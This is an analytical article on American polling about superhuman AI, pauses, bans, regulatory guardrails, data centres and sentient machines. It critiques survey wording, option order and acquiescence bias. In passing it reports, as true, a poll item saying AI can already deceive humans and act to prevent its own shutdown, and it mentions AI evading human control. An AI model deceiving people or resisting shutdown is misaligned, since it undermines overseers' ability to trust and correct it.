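Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible, and the table counts them among the bought in. (In its executive summary, Bryson Gillette put the bought-in share for expert-level AI at "just under 1-in-10". The firm's own tables have 17%, so it probably meant one in five.)

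The Future of Life Institute highlighted the 64% who wanted superhuman AI never, or not until it is safe. This is accurate, but it combines the 30% who said never with the 34% who might be glad to have superhuman AI once it is safe. An equally accurate headline with the opposite slant would be that 66% of Americans did not rule out building it.

Which total is more useful depends on the decision. Companies cannot currently show that a superhuman system would be safe, so the 64% all count as opposing building one now. If the question is whether people want superhuman AI to exist eventually, the 34% who answered "only once it is safe" belong with the people who would allow it, though perhaps not all of them. Some will think that nobody could ever prove such a system safe, so their answer amounts to never.

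The share of respondents who answered "never" was 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, while the share of enthusiasts barely changed. Respondents in 2018 were also less favorable towards more capable AI. If the questions were asked in the order of the published report, though, everyone considered expert-level AI first, and some people may have chosen a stricter answer for superhuman AI mainly to show that it is the bigger step.

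The answers also contain some noise. According to Bryson Gillette, 18% of the people who were not bought in on superhuman AI were ambiguous or bought in on expert-level AI. That is about 11.5% of all adults, and their position makes sense because they were more willing to accept the weaker AI than the stronger one. But the not-bought-in share is only about seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, so roughly 4% of adults must have been in the not-bought-in group for expert-level AI but not for superhuman AI. A few of them may have clicked "not sure" the second time, and others probably had no settled view of either.

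### Reasons for and against

Bryson Gillette also listed possible benefits of superhuman AI and asked how good a reason each was to develop it, then did the same for risks as reasons not to. These are the shares who called each one a good reason:

| Reason to develop superhuman AI | Good reason | Reason not to develop it | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
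| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Ending disease, aging and death | 58% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Space exploration and colonisation | 56% | Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

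Many people must have accepted reasons on both sides. If A% of a sample give one answer and B% give another, the smallest possible overlap is:

minimum overlap = A + B − 100

At least 33% of adults (67 + 66 − 100) thought both that solving science's major problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI and that possible extinction was a good reason not to. The true figure is probably much higher, since this minimum assumes that the two groups overlap as little as possible. People can consistently want the benefits and fear the risks. The ratings don't show which matters more to them, but the earlier question about whether to go ahead does, at least roughly.

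Medical benefits were a much less popular reason to go ahead with superhuman AI than with expert-level AI. For expert-level AI, 83% called curing diseases a good reason, the highest rating of any reason in the poll. For superhuman AI, 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason, and 22% called it a bad one. Respondents may have trusted superhuman AI less, but the two questions also described different benefits, and many people who would like a cure for cancer have doubts about a world in which nobody dies.

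The Future of Life Institute reported that the top reasons against building superhuman AI all concerned extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. But the ratings are too close to support much of a ranking. Only five points separate the highest-rated risk from the lowest, and the top four are within a point of one another, well inside the margin of error. It is odd that so many people rated human extinction and a change in society's values almost equally. Some respondents may have decided they disliked superhuman AI and then given every risk the same rating.

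Others may have misread the scale. Twenty-three percent called extinction a "bad" reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some presumably thought extinction too unlikely to count, but the question's double negative could easily have led hurried respondents who thought extinction would be very bad to click "very bad". Between 22% and 24% chose the "bad" side for each of the six risks, as one would expect if roughly the same people made the same mistake each time. If so, the published figures understate concern. Labels such as "a strong reason" and "a weak reason" would have avoided the problem.

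### Support for almost every kind of regulation

Respondents to the poll also rated several approaches to "advanced AI", a broader term than superhuman AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. The poll's other 64% figure measures something different, and as few as 28% of adults could have given both answers (64% + 64% − 100%).

"Slow, heavily regulated" development was more popular than the pause, with 73% support. About the same share wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulation like that for software came third. In the United States, a company needs the government's permission to sell a new drug but can usually release new software whenever it likes, so the two models are nearly opposite.

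Bryson Gillette ranked the software model of regulation above the pause, so at least 64% of adults must have supported that model. At least 37% therefore supported both the software model and the pharmaceutical model. By the same arithmetic, at least 37% supported both slow development and an immediate halt.

One likely explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could approve of all of them. The clearest sign of this is among respondents who said they worked in AI or machine learning. Of these, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

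A more charitable explanation for some of the overlap is that people who think AI companies face too few rules may see any regulation as an improvement. They could then approve of both drug-style and software-style rules without thinking them equally good. This doesn't explain the responses about AI workers. To find out what people prefer, a pollster has to make them choose, as the AI Policy Institute did in June 2026.

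The possibility that people said yes to everything weakens the 73% for heavy regulation and the 64% for a pause more than it weakens the 64% who were not persuaded about superhuman AI. The question behind that last figure had each person choose one position, so a habit of saying yes could not inflate it in the same way.

### Who should decide

When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most common answers were, in order, international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and technology companies. The order was the same for expert-level AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the two kinds of scientific organisation had a combined share of around half of adults, and national agencies were a very close second to the international bodies.

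People who supported building superhuman AI were the exception, and preferred to leave the decision to technology companies. This is consistent with their support, since those companies are trying to build it.

Americans had also put researchers near the top in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers led with 50%, just ahead of the US military with 49%. But the federal government ranked below most technology companies in that survey, whereas regulators ranked above the companies in 2025. Opinion may have changed, or the two questions may measure different things. Someone can have little confidence in a government agency and still prefer it to make the decision over a company with billions of dollars at stake.

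The popularity of international scientific organisations is hard to turn into a policy. No such organisation has the legal power to stop a company from training a model. A respondent might have been thinking of a laboratory that does its own research, like the European physics laboratory CERN, a body that inspects other people's work, or a panel of experts that writes reports. These would lead to very different futures for superhuman AI.

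### Did people who knew more want it less?

Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of AI with questions about what it can already do and what it might do later. About 24% scored high (12 or more correct answers out of 16), 61% moderate (8 to 11) and 15% low (7 or fewer).

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bought in on superhuman AI | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Ambiguous | 13% | 16% | 20% |
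| Bought in | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Solving science's major challenges is a good reason to develop it | 69% | 67% | 59% |

The 23-point gap between high and low scorers in the first row is far too large to be due to chance. With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, the margin of error for the difference is roughly seven points before weighting. The groups differed much less about the benefits. In both groups, 55% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to build superhuman AI.

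Bryson Gillette concluded that people who know more about current AI recognise its risks more readily and support stronger regulation. But its test of that knowledge gave points for knowing two alarming facts, that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents got the first right, and fewer still the second. Both are true, but someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to guess them, so a high score partly measures worry. The firm could check by rescoring everyone without those two questions. If the gap in views between high and low scorers stayed about the same, its conclusion would be much stronger.

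Age could explain some of the gap too. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older, while 36% of the low scorers were under 35. Older people were more likely to oppose going ahead with superhuman AI. The published tables don't compare high and low scorers of the same age.

People who did well on a knowledge test were more cautious about superhuman AI, but people who rated their own knowledge highly were keener on it. Among those bought in on superhuman AI, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI tools every day. Of those not bought in, 55% said they had only basic knowledge or none. An AI company and a campaigner could therefore each truthfully cite the result that suits their case.

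Some self-described experts may be overconfident, and others may know a lot that the test did not cover. Others may have answered carelessly, since people who click through an online survey to collect a reward tend to do badly on a knowledge test and may also claim expertise and approve of contradictory policies. Support for unrestricted development was 39% among low scorers and 46% among self-described experts, which is consistent with careless answering but does not prove it.

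### What respondents read first

Respondents gave their opinions after reading the description that named Meta and OpenAI and raised the possibility of AI going from expert-level to superhuman within weeks.

Naming Meta may have reduced support for superhuman AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Facebook (now Meta) was the least trusted of the organisations listed. Some people who oppose superhuman AI from Meta might accept it from a university or a public laboratory.

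The claim about speed could worry even people who would be comfortable with gradual change, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded many respondents. Bryson Gillette found that few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. A pollster could hardly ask about superhuman AI without describing it, and this description gave both sides of the argument, including attractions such as scientific discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers.

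Nobody can calculate the introduction's effect from the published results, because every respondent read the same text. Polls from spring 2023 about a six-month pause in AI development give some idea of how much an introduction can matter. According to a list compiled by AI Impacts, YouGov found 69% in favour and 13% against after a message supporting the pause. Another YouGov version, which included a short statement of opposition, found 60% in favour and 21% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording and estimated 51% support and 25% opposition.

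A majority of Americans would still oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions after a correction for a similar nine-point effect, but not after a correction for an 18-point effect. The smaller correction seems more plausible because the introduction to the 2025 poll was much closer to the balanced versions than to the message supporting a pause. Pollsters could settle the question cheaply by giving half the respondents a description that omits the companies and the claim about speed.

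### The claim to be first

The Future of Life Institute believed it had run the first large survey of American attitudes to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey has a good claim to being earlier. It had exactly as many respondents, took place seven years before, and covered high-level machine intelligence, which many people would call AGI. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll was smaller, but its question was about superintelligence. An academic-style survey series on AI, morality and sentience, run in 2021 and 2023, also included a question about banning AI smarter than humans. The Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* describes that series as nationally representative.

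The Future of Life Institute devoted most of its poll to very capable machines, defined two levels of capability and asked the same people about both. Earlier surveys had also asked Americans whether they wanted such machines, but only in a question or two among many about other aspects of AI.

### A simpler question in 2026

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits.

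In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI. Mousicos reported that 58% were opposed.

The 58% opposed in 2026 is six points below the 64% of a year earlier, but this doesn't show that opposition fell. The 2025 poll covered all adults and let people answer "only once it is safe". The 2026 result is for opposition to companies building superintelligence, so it could include people who would trust a government laboratory to build it. The 58% is also nearly double the 30% who said "never" in 2025, and much of that difference may be because the 2026 question didn't offer the safety condition. Without that option, people who would accept superintelligence only if humans could control it had to decide whether they expected humans to do so. In the 2026 poll, 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control.

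## Do people want a ban, a pause or safety rules?

The share of Americans who say they would stop the development of more powerful AI has ranged from about a fifth to nearly two thirds across polls, and it depends a great deal on what other options they are given. The clearest evidence of this comes from the AI Policy Institute's poll of 10–11 June 2026, in which 1,007 likely voters compared three policies in pairs.

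### Three policies in pairs

One policy was "no regulation". Another was a "ban" on building systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Many people would call this a pause, because it would apply only "for the time being". The third, "regulatory guardrails", would require companies to put safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI evading human control.

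The table lists the options in the order of the published questionnaire.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation | Ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| Ban | Guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Majorities preferred guardrails to a ban, and preferred either one to no regulation. The ranking was the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Guardrails are therefore what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that wins all its head-to-head votes. There isn't always one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

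Guardrails would probably also win if voters saw all three options at once. Voters whose favourite is guardrails should choose them over both alternatives, and at least 44% of voters did (78 + 66 − 100). At most 21% can have the ban as their favourite, because only 21% preferred it to guardrails. At most 8% can have no regulation as their favourite, because only 8% preferred it to guardrails.

A campaigner could quote the second row of the table as "most voters back a ban on more powerful AI", and an AI company could quote the third as "most voters reject a ban". Both would be citing a real majority from the same survey, but leaving out the alternative voters were offered, which produced that majority.

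At least 42% of voters (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. Even if all 13% who were unsure on the second question belonged to this group, at least 29% of voters chose the ban over no regulation and then guardrails over the ban. These answers are consistent, because a voter can like guardrails best and still prefer a ban to no regulation.

In its report on the poll, the AI Policy Institute interpreted the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated alternative than as a call for a ban. The fact that 42% dropped the ban supports that reading. Still, a sizeable minority, 21%, preferred a ban to guardrails, far more than the 8% who preferred no regulation to guardrails.

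Neither pairing quite matches the choice that lawmakers faced in June 2026, when companies were not entirely unregulated and the government was already testing some models before release by agreement with them. The institute asked voters to choose between voluntary and required review, and they preferred required review by 65% to 22%. It did not ask them to choose between voluntary review and a ban. Voluntary review would probably get more support against a ban than the 17% that no regulation got, since it did better than no regulation when the alternative was some form of compulsory rules.

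### What the guardrails promised

The description of guardrails makes them sound very effective. A voter who believed they would keep AI from evading human control had little reason to want a ban as well. But researchers don't know how to guarantee that control, and the institute's own report notes that reliable shutdown is an open problem in the academic literature. As with Tegmark's scenarios, people chose a policy assuming it would work.

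A voter could also read the guardrails as a ban. If a law required every advanced model to be incapable of evading human control, and no company could show this about its next model, that model would be illegal. Another voter could read the same words as a safety checklist that every company would pass. Both could choose guardrails and be counted together despite their disagreement.

The published wording of the three pairings also has no counterarguments, although the AI Policy Institute wrote that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The description of guardrails did not mention red tape or slower progress, and the description of the ban did not mention lost benefits.

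Other questions in the survey did include such arguments. After reading that too much regulation could slow American innovation, 68% chose a formal safety review for advanced models and 20% chose "light-touch oversight". After reading that AI companies understand the technology best, 62% wanted the government to lead on safety standards and 24% wanted the companies to. Both majorities are large, but smaller than 78% to 8%. The alternatives were also more attractive than no regulation, so it is unclear how much of the difference the arguments caused.

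Pollsters who weren't campaigning on the issue have found that most people want rules even if they slow development. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When Gallup asked about a similar trade-off, 9% put fast development ahead of rules on safety and data security, 11% were unsure, and the remaining 80% or so would keep the rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

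These results make the 78% figure for guardrails over no regulation more credible, but not the 66% figure for guardrails over a ban, because neither pollster offered a ban as an option in those questions.

An earlier poll may not provide the missing three-way comparison. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reported that 80% of voters preferred mandatory safety measures when presented with four broad approaches. It also reported that 24% preferred a non-restrictive approach, which brings the total to more than 100%. If both figures come from the same question, voters could favour more than one approach, so the 80% is not the result of a four-way vote.

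### Agreeing not to build smarter-than-human AI

In the June poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they control it, and 8% disagreed. Only 21% chose the ban over guardrails, while 66% preferred guardrails, even though the ban sounds similar to the statement in that both would halt development until somebody shows that the result is safe. At least 48% of voters (82 + 66 − 100) agreed with the statement and preferred guardrails to a ban.

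Those answers can be consistent. The ban could cover the next routine upgrade, while many people think AI smarter than humans is further off. The statement is also about what companies should do, not what should be illegal. Since the guardrails were supposed to prevent AI from evading human control, a voter could reasonably see them as the way to put the statement into practice.

Acquiescence probably accounts for some of the 82% as well. The institute didn't test for it by giving some voters an opposing statement.

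The rest of the survey does put a rough limit on the problem. Voters also said whether they supported or opposed eight individual proposals, all of which involved more oversight, restrictions or protections. The least popular, working with other countries on shared safety standards, had 55% support. Anyone who says yes to everything must be among that 55%. Suppose, absurdly, that all 55% were such people. They would supply 55 of the 82 points of agreement with the statement, and the other 27 would have to come from the remaining 45% of voters:

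27 / 45 = 60%

So most of the remaining voters would still have agreed. The limit isn't certain, because the eight proposals came with opposing arguments, a drawback or at least a description of what critics feared. Someone might agree with a bare statement but resist a proposal after reading an objection to it. The calculation rules out the simple explanation that people who agree with everything produced the whole majority.

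Many people also find the arguments on both sides persuasive. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress for regulating AI. This suggests that regulation can keep majority support even when people hear the objections to it.

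Acquiescence can't explain why support for the ban fell from 63% to 21%, because both figures come from forced choices.

### The same ban on data centres

The institute ran similar pairings about data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to develop and run AI. The options were to allow new data centres in the respondent's community with no AI-specific rules, allow them with guardrails on the AI systems, or not allow them.

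| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow with no AI rules | Do not allow | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Allow with no AI rules | Allow with guardrails | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| Do not allow | Allow with guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The majority ranking is again guardrails first, then a ban, then no AI rules. The ban was described in the same words both times, but support for it fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails.

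This 19-point fall is less than half the 42-point fall for the ban on more powerful AI. One reason may be that these guardrails covered matters such as safety, transparency and retraining for workers, but not a data centre's noise or its use of water and electricity, so people who objected to the building itself had no reason to switch. The data-centre ban also had no end date, unlike the ban on AI, so comparing the two falls can't show what caused the difference.

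The AI Policy Institute overstated this result in its press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), where it said that a data centre gets "majority support" once guardrails are attached. Only 47% chose that option over a ban. Guardrails were probably ahead, but their nine-point lead only slightly exceeds the margin of error, which is roughly 7.7 points with an effective sample of about 545.

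The press release also said that majorities in both parties, 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, would accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from the pairing in which both options allowed the data centre. Respondents who wanted no data centre could only pick the option they disliked less or say they weren't sure. When the choice was between guardrails and a ban, Democrats split 44% to 44% and Republicans preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%.

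### The order of the options and questions

The second option won every pairing in both tables. It also won the four other policy pairings in the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, such as voluntary versus required review. If voters saw the options in the published order, a tendency to pick the last one they read could have helped all ten winners.

The order of the options could also have exaggerated the fall in support for both bans. Each ban was listed second against no regulation and first against guardrails, so its position changed along with the alternative. The institute described its ordering as neutral, but the toplines don't show whether the survey software shuffled the options.

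The order of the options would need a very large effect to overturn the main result. Guardrails beat the ban on more powerful AI by 45 points. If support were actually tied, being listed second would have to add almost 23 points to an option's share to produce that lead. For data centres, about five points would be enough. The second option also didn't always win. In a question about goals, 71% chose the first option, keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies, over giving developers freedom to innovate.

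Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. If voters saw the questions in the published order, then before the three pairings the institute had asked them to agree or disagree with a statement that included the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful AI. Reading this could have made the option of no regulation look more reckless, and so raised support for both the ban and guardrails. Its effect on the choice between those two is harder to guess.

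Voters would also have seen guardrails as an option just before the institute asked them to choose between no regulation and a ban. More people were unsure in that pairing (19%) than in the other two (14% and 13%), perhaps because some of them still wanted guardrails.

### Pause, continue or slow down?

Three polls from September 2026 gave respondents different options. Politico commissioned one from the research firm Public First, which surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said AI is "good enough" and its developers should pause to reduce risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The remaining 21% chose neither.

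A smaller share of people chose the pause in this poll than had chosen a ban over no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's poll (63%), and a larger share chose continuing (31%) than had chosen no regulation (17%). One likely reason is that Public First gave people an argument for continuing. It also didn't say that continuing meant leaving AI unregulated, so people who wanted both progress and rules could choose it. But the polls were three months apart, and the institute polled likely voters while Public First polled all adults, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

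The phrase "good enough" makes the 48% harder to interpret because it combines an opinion about today's AI with a policy on future AI. Someone waiting for a treatment that only better AI could discover may think today's AI is nowhere near good enough and still want a pause because the risks are too high. To vote for a pause, that person would have to endorse something they don't believe. For others, the phrase may have made a pause more attractive by suggesting they would give up very little.

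In the same poll, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, while 48% chose the pause. At least 15% therefore saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, doubted that a pause would work, or wanted safety rules, which neither option mentioned.

The survey's timing may also have affected the answers, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, had recently called for slower development of advanced AI. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

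Slowing down is an option between pausing and carrying on, and most Americans wanted it in the CBS News poll published on 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which is one reason to prefer a slower pace to a halt.

The Quinnipiac University Poll of that month gave Americans four options for what US companies should do. Of those surveyed, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. A campaigner might combine these answers and report overwhelming support for restraint, at 77%, while an opponent could report that seven in ten Americans did not choose a halt.

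Quinnipiac's 30% and Public First's 48% may reflect much the same opinions. If Quinnipiac had not offered slowing down as an option, and 38% of the people who chose it had picked stopping instead, the 30% would have risen by 18 points to 48%. This is only an illustration, because the two polls also described stopping differently.

Some survey questions don't separate these positions. In December 2025, Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A supporter of a ban and a supporter of light safety checks would both have to choose "careful". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a widespread complaint that supporters of a ban, a pause or new rules could all share.

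The table shows how support for stopping has varied with the other options offered to respondents. It includes the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which people rated a pause by itself.

| Poll | Way of stopping | Alternative offered | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Immediate pause until proved safe | None | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% |
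| Public First, September 2026 | Pause, as AI is "good enough" | Continue, for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Guardrails | 21% |

Support is lower where people could choose another cautious option. But only the two AI Policy Institute rows compare the same voters' answers about the same ban, so the table can't show by how many percentage points each alternative lowered support.

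### A more neutral question in 2023

Pollsters were already worrying about wording in spring 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on certain kinds of AI research. YouGov asked three versions of a question about the pause and found 58% to 61% support and 19% to 23% opposition. Rethink Priorities then wrote its own version to see whether more neutral wording would change the result.

Rethink Priorities made two changes to reduce demand effects, where a question hints at the answer the pollster wants. It wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one YouGov version had put the number at more than 1,000. It also added a short account of the opposing view from other technology leaders. It estimated that 51% of adults were in support, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

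Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. The drop of seven to ten points shouldn't all be attributed to the new wording, because YouGov still found 60% support when its question included a short statement of opposition. Within YouGov's polling, an opposing statement seems to have made little difference.

The two organisations also recruited respondents from different sources. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 people from Prolific, an online pool of research participants. It then used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with traits such as age, education and party, and to predict from those patterns how the whole adult population would answer. YouGov surveyed members of its own panel. Either difference could have moved the result by several points.

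Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and estimated that 70% of adults would say yes. Monmouth University had used very similar wording three months earlier and found 55%. That 15-point gap is larger than the gap over the pause. Opinion may have moved during a busy few months for AI, or the two samples may have differed. Either way, a gap of seven to ten points between two pollsters is weak evidence that wording changed the answers.

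Rethink Priorities warned that the subject was probably new to most of its respondents and that some of their answers might be pseudo-opinions, also called nonattitudes. It was already doing qualitative research on how people think about the subject.

### How to test the wording properly

A pollster needs to assign people to different versions of a question at random to measure the effect of wording. The AI Policy Institute said that it used such "split-sample experiments" for several subjects in the June poll. The toplines label the few questions that went to only some of the voters, but show no split for the pairings on AI or data centres, so it appears that everyone answered every pairing. That means a difference between two groups of people can't explain why support for the ban fell by 42 points. But the poll can't separate the effect of the alternative from the effects of the order of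 the questions, the position of the options and the generous description of guardrails.

A better experiment would give each person just one pairing, with the options in random order. Four groups would be enough to answer the main questions:

- A ban or no regulation, in the institute's words.
- A ban or guardrails, in the institute's words.
- A ban or guardrails, with a note that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work.
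- A ban or voluntary testing by the government.

Comparing the first two groups would show how much the alternative offered affects people's answers when they haven't seen the other questions. Comparing the second and third would show how much support for guardrails depends on the promise that they will work. The fourth group would be asked about something closer to the policy that companies actually had in June 2026.

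The experiment would need a larger sample than the institute's. For two groups of the same size, the margin of error on the difference between them is at most:

1.96 × √(0.5/n)

Here n is the effective sample size of each group. Splitting the institute's sample in half would give each group an effective size of about 272 and a margin of 8.4 points. That is enough to detect a 42-point fall, but not subtler effects of wording. A margin of five points needs an effective size of about 768 per group. If weighting reduced precision as much as it apparently did in June, that would require about 1,420 interviews per group, or 5,700 in total. The total is less than half the number in Blue Rose Research's survey about a world without paid work.

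Suppose support for the ban was 63% in the first group and 21% in the second, as in June, and 40% in the third. Telling people that guardrails might fail would then have restored 19 of the 42 points that the ban lost. If support in the third group were also 21%, most people would be choosing guardrails over a ban even after reading that the guardrails might not work.

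## What long-term future do people want for humans and machines?

Some researchers have asked people what long-term future they want, including whether machines should be able to feel, whether people should merge with them, whether a machine should govern, and how bad it would be if humanity ended. A voter can support guardrails, a pause or a ban without having thought about these questions.

### Sentient machines, enhanced humans and uploaded minds

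The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies which beings people extend moral concern to, surveyed 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023 for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute defines sentience as the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. It recruits respondents through opt-in online panels and matches them to the census on age, sex, race, region, education and income. These are not probability samples, although the institute calls them nationally representative.

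The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives these results for 2023:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Ban artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% |
| Ban sentient AI | 69% |
| Global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs | 70% |
| Global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% |

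In addition, 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers.

The last four results in the table are within three points of one another, although they cover things as different as machines that can feel and people with machine parts. The institute didn't define "AI-enhanced humans" or "robot-human hybrids", and acknowledges that it is unclear what respondents had in mind. Taken literally, a ban on AI-enhanced humans could cover someone with an AI-powered hearing aid, but the institute presumes that respondents were thinking of something more futuristic. It also suggests that they may have been reacting to advanced AI in general, defending what they see as distinctively human, or expressing a preference for things as they are.

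Enhancement got more support when a pollster described it as a benefit. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 53% called expanding human capabilities and consciousness a good reason to build superhuman AI. The results on enhanced humans, hybrids and uploading each come from a single AIMS question, so they are weak evidence about any particular technology. A pollster could learn more by asking separately about an implant that restores speech after a stroke and one that improves a healthy person's memory.

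People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised support for the bans, and another AIMS question gives a rough idea of how much. When the institute asked whether people supported regulation that slows AI development, 71% did, but when it asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37% did. These figures add up to 108%, while consistent answers would total at most 100%. If the opposition figure is accurate, true support could be no higher than 63%, eight points below the published result. Subtracting eight points from support for each ban would still leave a majority for all of them, though only 55% for the ban on smarter-than-human AI.

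### A later wave, and a survey with a different answer

The institute repeated the survey in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,099 people from the usual kind of panel with 1,510 from Prolific, an online pool of research participants. A ban on sentient AI had 66% support in the usual sample and 57% in the Prolific one.

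In earlier waves, support was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023, so it may be rising slowly. But the two 2024 samples differ by more than the whole rise since 2021, and the institute's figures for 2023 range from 62% to 70%, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

The Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and less religious, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other respondents. Pauketat and colleagues found that differences like these mostly didn't explain why the samples' attitudes differed. Researchers therefore can't rely on weighting to make a Prolific sample's answers match those of the institute's usual sample.

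These percentages also leave out everyone who answered "no opinion". If 15% of the usual sample had no opinion on the ban, the reported 66% would be 56% of all respondents.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found much less support for a ban. In their May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, 31% agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling.

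Part of the gap arises because AIMS would have left out people with no opinion, while the 31% support for the ban is a share of all respondents, including the 28% who took no side. Excluding that 28% raises support to 43%, which is still 23 points below the AIMS result from later the same year.

The rest of the gap has several possible causes. "Sentient AI" may bring film villains to mind more readily than "subjective experience" does. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person seven statements chosen at random from a set of fourteen that included milder policies such as regulation. Someone who had just endorsed regulation may have felt less need for a ban, as voters did when the AI Policy Institute offered them guardrails. Only about 410 people saw each statement, so the ten-point lead for opponents of a ban has a margin of error of about eight points.

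Opinion was reversed when the question was about developers, with 41% agreeing that they should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreeing. Some people apparently want companies to refrain but don't want a law to make them. Regulation had broader support, as 66% wanted it immediately and 70% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems.

Together, the two surveys show that Americans are wary of building machines that feel, but they don't establish that most want to outlaw such machines.

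### Opposing sentient AI and protecting it

Many of the people who would ban sentient AI also think it would deserve decent treatment. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. In the supplementary survey that year, 68% agreed that people must not cause unnecessary suffering to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, if the models develop the capacity to suffer.

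These views are compatible because one is about whether to create a being and the other is about how to treat it once it exists. For example, concern for dogs could lead someone to want breeders to stop producing dogs that can hardly breathe, and also to insist that every such dog gets veterinary care.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could produce artificial experience, because it might create new forms of suffering. A machine that can suffer could be copied thousands of times and put to work, and its owners might never notice the suffering. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to support both a ban and protections in case the ban fails.

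A person could also give the same two answers out of fear. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. So someone may support a ban to protect people or to protect the machines. The published totals don't separate these motives, but a follow-up question about reasons could.

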